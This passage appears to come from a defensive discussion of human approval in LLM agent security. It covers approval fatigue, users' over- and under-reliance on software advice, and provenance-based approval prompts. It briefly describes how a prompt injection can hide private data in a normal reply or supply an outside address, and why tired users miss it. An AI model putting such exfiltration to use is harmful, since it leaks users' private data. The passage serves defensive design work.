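Most of these designs rely on a person for the hardest cases, which works only if that person reads and understands each request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions, and that people stop reading requests they find annoying. They also cite research which found that experts often ignore useful advice from software, while other users rely on it too much, so expertise doesn't fully solve the problem.

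How well a person can check a request before approving it also depends on how it appears. An email is fairly easy to check on a desktop screen but much harder to check through a voice assistant. A person asked to approve a list of computer commands may not understand them. Even a careful user can miss private data that an injection has hidden in an otherwise normal reply.

An assistant that asks for approval before every step trains its user to click "yes", so it makes sense to ask rarely and to explain why the action needs approval. A system that tracks where data came from could send a message without asking when the user chose the recipient, and ask only when the address came from someone else's email. The request could show who supplied the address and which private files the message draws on, which would give the user a concrete reason to refuse.
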